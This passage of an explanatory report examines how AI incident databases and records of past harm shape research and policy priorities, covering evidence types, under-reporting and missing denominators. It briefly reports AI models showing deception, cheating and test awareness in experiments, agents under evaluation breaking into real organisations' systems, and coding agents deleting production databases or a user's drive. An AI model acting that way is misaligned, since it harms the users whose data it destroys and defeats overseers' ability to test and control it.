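# How Records of Past Harm Shape Which AI Risks Get Research and Policy Attention

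## What does it mean to rank AI risks by the harm already recorded?

AI creates many kinds of risk, from faked voices and wrong medical advice to lost jobs and new weapons. Funders have limited money, legislatures have limited time, and AI companies have limited staff to test their systems, so each has to put some risks ahead of others. An obvious way to choose is data-driven prioritisation, which means ranking risks by measured past harm, usually by how often it has occurred and how bad it was.

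Deepfake fraud and an AI-assisted engineered pandemic illustrate how the method treats different risks. In deepfake fraud, a criminal uses AI to imitate a real person's voice or face and persuades somebody to send money. In an AI-assisted engineered pandemic, someone builds a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help and releases it. The second International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts prepared for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both fraud and biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe executives who authorised transfers of millions, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. They have no similar cases to describe for an AI-assisted engineered pandemic, because none has happened.

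Whether fraud or the pandemic should get the next research grant or law depends on the measure used to rank them. Fraud ranks higher on frequency because it has recorded cases and the pandemic has none. On severity, the pandemic ranks higher because a bad one could kill millions, while voice-cloning fraud takes money from one person or firm at a time. The evidence for fraud is stronger, but it consists of many cases without a reliable total. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how often AI-enabled crime occurs, and how much damage it does, remain limited.

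Risks can be compared by multiplying probability by severity, but past cases are almost no help in estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deepfake fraud causes 100,000 losses a year averaging $10,000 each, or $1 billion in all, and that an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If AI adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of such a pandemic, the two risks have the same expected yearly cost. If it adds 1 in 1,000, the pandemic risk is ten times larger, and if it adds 1 in a million, the fraud risk is a hundred times larger. Past cases can be used to estimate the fraud losses, at least roughly. But four years without an AI-assisted pandemic would be little evidence for any of these probabilities over the others, because even at 1 in 1,000 a year the chance of seeing none in that time is 99.6%.

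The calculation also counts only the risk that AI adds, which researchers call the marginal risk. Fraudsters impersonated people long before voice cloning, and states built biological weapons without chatbots. The marginal risk is often harder to measure than the total risk.

### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

People use "hazard", "risk" and "harm" loosely, and arguments about AI policy sometimes depend on the differences between them. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as software that clones a voice. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with how serious it would be. Harm is damage to people, property, rights or the environment. It counts as realised harm once it has occurred and someone can trace it at least partly to an AI system.

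An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or allegedly caused, harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a caller uses a clone of a director's voice to ask a finance clerk for money, the call is an incident if she wires the money and a near miss if she hangs up and calls the director back. AI incident databases differ on whether to count near misses.

Some people have taken their own lives after extended conversations with chatbots, and Bengio and colleagues note that investigations into these deaths are continuing. Nobody has yet established what part the chatbots played, but the deaths already qualify as incidents because the definition above includes the word "alleges".

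The track record of a kind of harm is the set of documented cases of it. A possible harm with no documented case is an unrecorded risk.

### Three kinds of evidence

Past cases are the most persuasive evidence because the harm was real. But somebody has to notice the event, report it and work out what the AI system contributed. Past cases also involve older systems, which may be weaker than the ones on sale now.

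Tests and experiments can produce evidence before anyone gets hurt. When researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model problems in troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, it outperformed 94% of the virology experts they tested. This is good evidence of what the model knows, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with it, since the attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures.

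Forecasts and theory cover what nobody has yet seen in the world or the laboratory. They make up much of the argument about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think it is implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

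Evidence for a risk can go from theoretical to empirical without anyone being harmed. In Transformer's February interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year" and that researchers were starting to see empirical evidence for them. He was talking about early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use information about its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Most of that evidence came from laboratory experiments and pre-release tests. This is a significant change for someone who weighs all three kinds of evidence, but it doesn't affect a ranking based strictly on past harm, because the tests harmed no one.

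### Why a record may be empty

When a risk has no track record, people often say there is no evidence of harm. This is easy to confuse with evidence that there is no harm, which is a much stronger claim. It requires somebody to have looked in a way that would probably have found the harm if it were there.

Researchers did look for effects on employment. Bengio and colleagues cite two national-level studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible relationship between AI exposure or adoption and changes in overall employment. A large effect should have been visible in such data, so the result is some evidence that AI had not yet cut overall employment by much, although it does not rule out losses among particular groups.

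In 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards even though its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testing was limited, and Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would find such evidence, so it did not treat the lack of evidence as reassurance.

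A risk may have no track record for any of three reasons. The simplest is that the harm has not happened, as with an AI-assisted pandemic.

The harm may also have happened without anyone noticing. Researchers often define manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness, so victims often don't know there is anything to report. In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the slant. Fraud victims usually do find out, but they may be too embarrassed to report it.

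Finally, people may see the damage clearly but be unable to tie it to an event. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online labour platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. But an individual writer would struggle to name the day or the system responsible for a lost commission, so there is no incident to report.

A risk may have no recorded harm because the harm has not happened, because nobody noticed it, or because nobody could connect it to an event. In the first case the record is accurate, and the only open question is about the future. In the other two the record is wrong. Anyone who ranks risks by past harm needs to know which case applies, but can't tell from the blank record alone.

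### Which AI risks have a track record?

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025. The table condenses their findings.

| Risk | Harm on record | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI | Many documented cases | Strong on individual cases, weak on totals |
| Errors by AI systems | Medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs, financial losses | Strong that errors cause harm, thin on AI agents |
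| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI in real operations | Strong on use, unclear on whether AI has made attacks worse overall |
| Manipulation | Some documented cases | Strong in experiments, limited outside them |
| Weakened human autonomy | Poorer critical thinking; loneliness among a small share of companion-app users | Early |
| Job losses | Declines for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | Mixed, with no effect on overall employment |
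| Biological and chemical weapons | None cited | Disputed, with conflicting results on how much AI helps novices |
| Loss of control | None cited | Laboratory demonstrations and theory |

Unlike most entries in the table, non-consensual sexual imagery has a measured rate. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. The number of people surveyed is the denominator of that rate. Deepfake fraud has many recorded cases but no denominator, so nobody can say with confidence how likely a given person is to lose money to it.

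The evidence on cyberattacks has a different weakness. Bengio and colleagues have little doubt that attackers use AI, but they are unsure whether it has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since a rise in the count could also come from better detection. There is a track record of AI-assisted attacks, but not yet a good measure of how much risk AI adds.

This part of the table has also aged fastest. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with humans stepping in at critical decision points. At that time Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Incidents in 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations, have made that finding outdated and weakened the report's judgement that agents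 could not reliably carry out long attacks. These incidents still don't meet the definition of loss of control given above, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

The disagreement over biological weapons is about how much the tests show. Researchers found little or no effect in early experiments on whether AI helps people with relevant tasks, but the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative. In a more recent experiment, AI systems without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed and want larger studies.

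The table omits some documented harms. The 2025 edition of the report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which are the least understood. Their absence does not mean that these harms are rare or speculative.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was already out of date when it was published in January 2025. After the text was completed on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early results for o3, which made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had thought out of reach. There was no public information on what the model could do in the real world, so the public had no evidence to confirm or rule out major new risks. In a note added to the report, Bengio concluded that policymakers will often have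 to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence.

The first edition called this problem the "evidence dilemma", and Bengio and colleagues restated it a year later. AI capabilities change quickly, while collecting and assessing evidence about their effects on society takes time. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Funding more research only partly solves this, because the evidence can become outdated as models improve, as the early experiments on biological weapons quickly did.

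The United Nations has since taken up the same problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. This warning emphasizes the risk of waiting, whereas Bengio and colleagues had also raised the risk of acting too early. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In its announcement, the United Nations (2026) observed that governments are already making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty.

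Some people think research and regulation should prioritize harms that have already occurred, because their victims are real and people can check the evidence. Others think some harms that have not yet occurred deserve attention now, because they could be so large or so hard to reverse that waiting for a first case would be a mistake.

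## How are AI harms counted, and what can the counts show?

Anyone who ranks AI risks by past harm needs a list of past harms. No authority keeps a complete list, because few laws require anyone to report AI incidents. Much of the research relies instead on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020 and is maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative.

### How a case enters the AI Incident Database

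On 14 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about Rebecca Green, who had agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that turns a consultation into notes, transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe added a false claim that she was taking illegal drugs. By mid-September, the AI Incident Database listed the case as Incident 1695.

Anyone can submit a published report to the database, and the editors also search for cases themselves. An editor reads each submission and decides whether it meets the definition of an incident. Green's case is easy to decide because it involves a named patient, a particular appointment, an AI system and an alleged harm.

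If the AI Incident Database already has an entry for an event, a new report of that event goes under the same entry. Otherwise the event gets its own number. This grouping keeps a famous case from being counted many times. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 3,000 reports for about 750 incidents, or roughly four per incident.

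The editors depend on news stories, lawsuits and company statements. They often can't find out how the AI system worked, how many people it harmed, or whether the harm would have happened without it. Many titles in the database, including the one for Green's case, therefore contain the word "reportedly".

Researchers then add labels so that others can search and compare the cases. One set of labels, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the harm and separates tangible damage, such as an injury, from intangible damage, such as a violation of rights. Another set describes the technical causes and marks each as known or possible. Labeling is slow, and by 2024 annotators had applied each set to only about 200 incidents.

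Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses the database as its main source on incidents because its records are reliable and stable. But human review means that cases are added late, and the collection leans toward English-language media and prominent events.

### Incidents, issues and hazards

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The database therefore includes near misses. In February 2026, for example, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient potentially inappropriate fluids, but a clinician intervened.

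But an incident report has to describe an event. By 2022, submissions without one had piled up in the review queue. One news story covered an AI "prosecutor" in China but described no wrongful charge. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships but gave no specific case. A third submission described how small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. McGregor and colleagues thought people could learn from such reports and prevent some of the harms, so they created a separate category, "issues", for alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

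The commonly quoted annual totals include only incidents. The database can list the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic as an issue, but this won't add to the totals until someone alleges an actual event or a near miss.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident as an event involving actual harm and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss can therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

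Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. This is one incident in the database, as is the false note in Green's medical record. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors could instead count each family separately, and that it is unclear when the harm began or ended.

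Chatbots make this problem worse because one model can repeat the same error for thousands of users. The editors proposed a category of "variants" for incidents that share a known incident's cause, kind of harm and AI system.

### Two automated trackers

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect and classify reports of AI incidents, work that editors do for the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the reports come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model filters out events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the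 most common label among its articles.

Another model then writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model assesses whether any of them belong with the new one.

The OECD's monitor is fast and covers many languages, but the OECD does not independently verify the news stories. The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days and is likely to count later articles as a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company months after a death, the lawsuit may therefore appear as a new incident.

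Duplicates and general stories that combine many events can distort the count a great deal. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general stories. For 2024, the same procedure reduced eight entries to one.

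An entry can also group far too many harms together. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), a single entry in the monitor, covers $893 million in US losses, £1.28 billion of fraud in the UK and a wave of online gambling fraud in Africa.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and labels each incident by type of risk, cause, severity of harm and the risk tier it would fall into under the European Union's AI Act. The software stores a short justification for each label so that researchers can investigate mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, far more than human annotators had managed. It also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that any trends are only indicative.

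In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared how eight language models and two human experts labeled ten incidents. The experts' agreement on severity scored only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.56 on the EU risk tiers, but four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final verdict less than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on every set of labels.

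That improvement may not hold for other incidents, because the team tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the test. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. The experts' disagreement about severity matters more for data-driven prioritisation, which depends on measuring how bad each harm was. Two people with a background in AI research often gave different ratings after reading the same reports and following the same instructions, so a model that does as well as they did has not met a high standard.

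### The latest totals

Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022. TechRound, a news site, reported 346 for 2025, based on an analysis by Cybernews. The two counts probably differ because they were taken on different dates and editors keep adding cases to past years. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) both warn that their totals may not match the database's current ones for this reason.

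Editors can add incidents to the database years after they happen. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries added between February and April 2026. Atherton, one of the database's editors, had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases that others had missed, and found a fake video from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. His previous roundup covers another 108 entries, including one for an event in 2020.

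Growth from one year to the next is therefore hard to measure unless the database has had the same amount of time to collect incidents from both years. The newest figures also need caution, because a new entry can describe an old event. Incident numbers rose from 1470 at the end of April 2026 to 1697 by late September, which is nearly 50 new entries a month, up from about 36 a month between February and April. Incident 1690, for example, was listed in September but comes from an October 2022 news story about a police lieutenant in Kansas.

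The OECD monitor counts many more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the database's total for all of 2025, with a six-month average of 326. The two projects collect and group news differently, so the gap between their counts is weak evidence of how much harm there is, though both counts have risen sharply.

### Which harms dominate the record?

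Fraud and deepfakes make up a large share of recorded AI incidents. Cybernews found deepfakes in 179 of its 346 incidents for 2025. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents that involve malicious actors. About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the Initiative.

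Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incident reports. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined, and reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

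Atherton sorted his 109 entries by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud with synthetic media | 22 |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 |
| Misuse of privacy, identity, voice or likeness | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and harassment | 11 |
| False citations, quotations and evidence | 10 |
| Chatbots and companions, including self-harm | 9 |
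| Policing and public-sector decisions | 7 |
| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 |
| Failures of AI agents and workflow software | 7 |
| Cybersecurity and malicious automation | 5 |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 |

Scams rank first partly because of where Atherton looked. Nine of the 22 scam entries are from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least seven of those nine concern videos from 2023 or 2024. If he had searched employment tribunal or hospital records instead, the ranking might have been different.

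News coverage also affects the ranking. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed rises, if coverage shifts to other themes. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise in incidents reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

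### The denominator problem

Even a perfect count of harms would not measure risk. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count means little without the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting may have improved. Each explanation calls for a different policy. Santoro considers this missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

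Self-driving cars are the exception, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and there are good data on miles driven. A regulator can therefore calculate crashes per million miles and use that rate to compare a company that has ten cars with one that has a thousand, or this year with last year.

Nobody can calculate the rate of harm from AI in hiring. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and more than 90% of employers with such software use it to make the first cut. But employers don't have to disclose when AI helped to screen someone, and vendors don't report how many applicants their products reject. A lawsuit can establish that an applicant suffered discrimination, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI has influenced.

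Health care has better records, but it is unclear which denominator to use when calculating a rate of harm. Santoro considers three: AI outputs, clinical decisions made with AI advice, and patient encounters in which AI is active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 10 injuries after AI errors in a year. If AI was active in 1,000 encounters, contributed to 5,000 decisions and produced 200,000 outputs, the injury rate is 1 in 100 encounters, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 20,000 outputs. A vendor and a patient's lawyer would therefore have reason to choose different denominators.

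Hospitals can't calculate the middle figure today because most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Better logging would fix that. Even an accurate rate, though, wouldn't show that AI had caused the injuries. To establish that, researchers would have to compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors worked without AI.

### What a 55% rise could mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harmful events get into the database. Recorded incidents rose 55%, from 233 to 362, but we can't work out from that figure alone how much each factor changed. The assumptions in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

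| Illustrative assumption | What the 55% rise would then mean |
|---|---|
| Use doubled, and the share of events reported stayed the same | Harm per use fell 22% |
| Use grew 25%, and the share reported stayed the same | Harm per use rose 24% |
| The share reported went from 10% to 15% | True events rose about 4%, from 2,330 to 2,413 |
| The share reported went from 10% to 8% | True events rose 94%, from 2,330 to 4,525 |

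If use doubled and the share reported also rose from 10% to 15%, harm per use fell by almost half. The same 55% rise is compatible with AI becoming either much safer or more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm in the case of chatbots and self-harm. They started with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to every chatbot, then used OpenAI's gradings of its models' responses to estimate in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

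By this estimate, the number of bad conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations of this kind tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

The estimated fall in the rate depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's gradings. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing by the number of conversations gives that share back. They also had to assume that other companies' chatbots, including the companion apps popular with teenagers, behave like ChatGPT. Once they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, 59% of their model's weight was on a fall in the rate, 10% was on a rise, and the rest was on no clear answer.

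The method could not produce rates for deepfake scams or cyberattacks because there was no usable count of attempts to serve as the denominator. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported.

### What the counts are good for

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen. Green's experience is evidence that an AI scribe can invent drug use and put it in a patient's record, however many appointments scribes transcribe correctly. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms as a lower bound on the true number, which is reasonable once somebody has removed duplicates and checked the allegations.

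Comparing entries can reveal a pattern that the people involved in each case would not see. The scams that Atherton found in the Balkans used fake videos of trusted local figures, including doctors, to sell creams and remedies for high blood pressure or joint pain. A health ministry that learns of the scams from a neighbouring country can warn its own public. In the United States, a police lieutenant in Kansas and an officer in California each used the same brand of licence-plate reader to track a woman he was or had been involved with. These two cases are a reason to check who can search that system, although they don't show how often it is misused.

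The record can also give early warning. Atherton's roundup has seven entries on AI agents and workflow software. In one, a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted a company's production database and its snapshots. In another, a Cursor agent reportedly deleted a different company's production database while working on a test environment. In a third, Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache. With seven entries out of 109, this harm would rank low by frequency. But in these three cases an agent could delete data it didn't need to touch, and a company can restrict that access without knowing how often such accidents happen.

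## Which harms seldom enter the record?

Mengesha and colleagues count six steps that a harm must get through before it appears in an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

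The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of voice-cloning frauds and 50% of unfair loan refusals get through each step. After six steps, about 12% of the frauds and 1.6% of the refusals are left. If the two harms were equally common, the database would list more than seven frauds for every refusal.

### Harms without an event

MIT's incident tracker rates every case for 13 types of harm on a five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. The tracker can only rate incidents, and a gradual loss of work like that of the freelance writers mentioned earlier doesn't produce any, so adding a fourteenth type of harm wouldn't help. Loss of skill doesn't produce incidents to report either. For example, a junior programmer who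 lets an AI system write all her code may never learn to debug it.

Some definitions of an incident are even stricter. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) took its cases from two databases, one of which requires an incident to be sudden.

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the 721 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in August 2024 for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", then read the matches. Only 57 incidents, or 8%, concerned AI's effects on workers. The word "hiring" led to 21 of them and "unemployment" to four. These counts don't show how many cases are missing, but they fit the explanation above, since a biased recruiting tool gives a reporter a company and a victim to write about, while a gradual fall in demand for illustrators may provide neither.

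The OECD's monitor draws on far more news, which does cover job losses, but often as predictions. Ledford found 600 US entries in the monitor affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024. The monitor labelled 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%.

Media coverage of labour-market disruption is growing. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups its 14 themes by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) lists labour-market disruption among the themes with increasing coverage.

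### Harms the victim cannot see

Atherton's roundup includes a report that a facial-recognition error led police to arrest a Tennessee woman, who then spent months in jail. The harm was obvious to her, but an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may not realize there was an error, because the rejection letter is the same one every other unsuccessful applicant gets.

Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down female applicants, is Incident 37 in the AI Incident Database. A woman with a low score could not have discovered the bias from her own rejection. Somebody had to compare the scores of many men and women, and normally only the employer or software vendor has those scores. Employers rarely have to disclose that they used AI to screen applicants, so most people wouldn't know to ask.

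Even when such a case comes to light, it may be unclear who built the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviewed all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The developer was unknown in 32% of the incidents it categorized as harming people who had not chosen to use the AI, such as job applicants.

### What only the company knows

In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that helped people browse the web. Users found that it sometimes turned hostile and even threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the case to illustrate selective disclosure. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them, because doing so would not have helped its public relations.

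Bing Chat isn't really an example of a hidden harm, because users saw its threats and the event became public. Only the explanation stayed inside Microsoft, which makes it harder for other developers to avoid the same mistake.

In a closer case from Atherton's roundup, OpenAI allegedly did not alert Canadian police to violent chats that ChatGPT had flagged before a February 2026 school shooting in British Columbia. Without the shooting, people outside OpenAI might never have heard about those chats.

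Companies also choose which statistics to publish. The previous section's estimate of how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users depends on figures that OpenAI released voluntarily. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, there was no equivalent figure for Google's Gemini, the second-largest chatbot by share of users.

Companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand internal documents. Casper and colleagues quote advice from FindLaw, a legal website, describing how an engineer creates evidence against the company by emailing a supervisor about a possible design fault. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California ruling on the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks they had discussed internally. An AI engineer who takes this advice will raise her concern in conversation,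 and investigators may later find no record of it. Casper and colleagues make a good case that the incentive exists, but they don't show how often AI companies act on it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies disclose when the law requires it. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models labelled the type of risk in each incident and in the companies' filings, and people checked samples of the labels.

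In half of the 1,901 cases, the company's filings before and after the incident did not mention that type of risk. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither Alphabet's previous filing nor its next one mentioned that type of risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

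Companies aren't necessarily concealing the harms they omit, because they don't have to report a harm that costs investors nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because they were not registered with the Commission. The incidents were also already in a database, mostly because of press coverage, so the study can't show how many others companies know about. It suggests that we would know very little about AI harms if we relied only on what companies tell their investors.

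Employees and students may also conceal AI use that their employer or university forbids, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* points out. The AI's mistakes can then pass for ordinary human ones.

### People outside the English-language news

Almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database come from English-language media, according to Richards and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors send in articles about incidents that they come across, so the database partly reflects what they happen to read.

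Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No borrower can afford to sue, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. Real cases outside the English-speaking world also get missed, such as the Balkan scams that Atherton added years later.

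Researchers can overlook the same people. Casper and colleagues point out that Western discussions of fairness often focus on race and gender, while India also has caste, more religious conflict and 22 official languages. A hiring tool that marked down applicants with surnames common among lower castes could pass every test for race and gender bias.

Children face a different barrier. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children. All came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. The researchers did not record where the incidents took place, so their figures can't show which countries are missing.

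### Harms that are hard to measure

Some harms stay out of the evidence because researchers have no easy way to test for them. Casper and colleagues cite bias in language models as an example. Explicit bias is usually easy to spot, and developers can train a model not to make harmful statements about a group. But models trained this way still show implicit bias in the words and ideas they associate with different people.

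Suppose a model writes reference letters and calls men "leaders" slightly more often than it does women. No single letter is offensive, so a company that tests only for explicit insults could report that it had found no bias. Each woman may be pleased with her letter. To find the bias, a researcher would have to generate hundreds of letters that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the wording. Even then, she would not know whether the wording had kept anyone from getting a job.

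A test can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review of benchmarks, or standard tests, meant to assess whether AI systems are harmless. Many of the scores mostly reflected the model's general capability, so a more capable model could appear safer even if it did just as much harm.

Researchers' choice of topics also affects which harms are recorded. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance appeared far more often than user rights or ethical principles. They also note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They infer from this that the field will produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. That seems likely, but neither count is evidence that researchers missed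 any particular harm.

### Harms that take years

Atherton's roundup includes the case of a patient who had a stroke after sinus surgery in 2022, allegedly in part because a clinical navigation system gave faulty guidance. The case entered the database in 2026, but such late entries matter less once editors catch up.

Harms that take years to develop are harder to deal with. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a harm that appears only after five years of use could not have appeared by 2026. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* names dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems as harms that build slowly in children and are probably under-counted. If a girl starts confiding in a chatbot at ten and struggles with friendships at sixteen, her parents will find it hard to say what part the chatbot played. By then the company will probably have replaced the model several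 times.

For this reason, a record of a young technology contains mostly harms that appear quickly. We would expect it to contain few slow harms whether or not more will appear later.

### How much is missing?

Nobody knows what share of AI harms the databases contain, because finding out would require a separate, complete count. For a few harms, the databases can at least be compared with another source.

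In the ten-country survey described earlier, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made sexual images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country with 10 million adults would have 220,000 victims. Atherton's roundup of three months of additions from around the world has 11 entries for synthetic sexual abuse and harassment. Some of those entries involve several victims, and the survey covers a longer period, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

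The other comparison is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million bad conversations about self-harm in 2025, and found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AI Incident Database. But most of the bad answers in these conversations may not have led to any injury, so the comparison shows that the database misses nearly all the dangerous conversations, not how many deaths it misses.

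### What the record exaggerates

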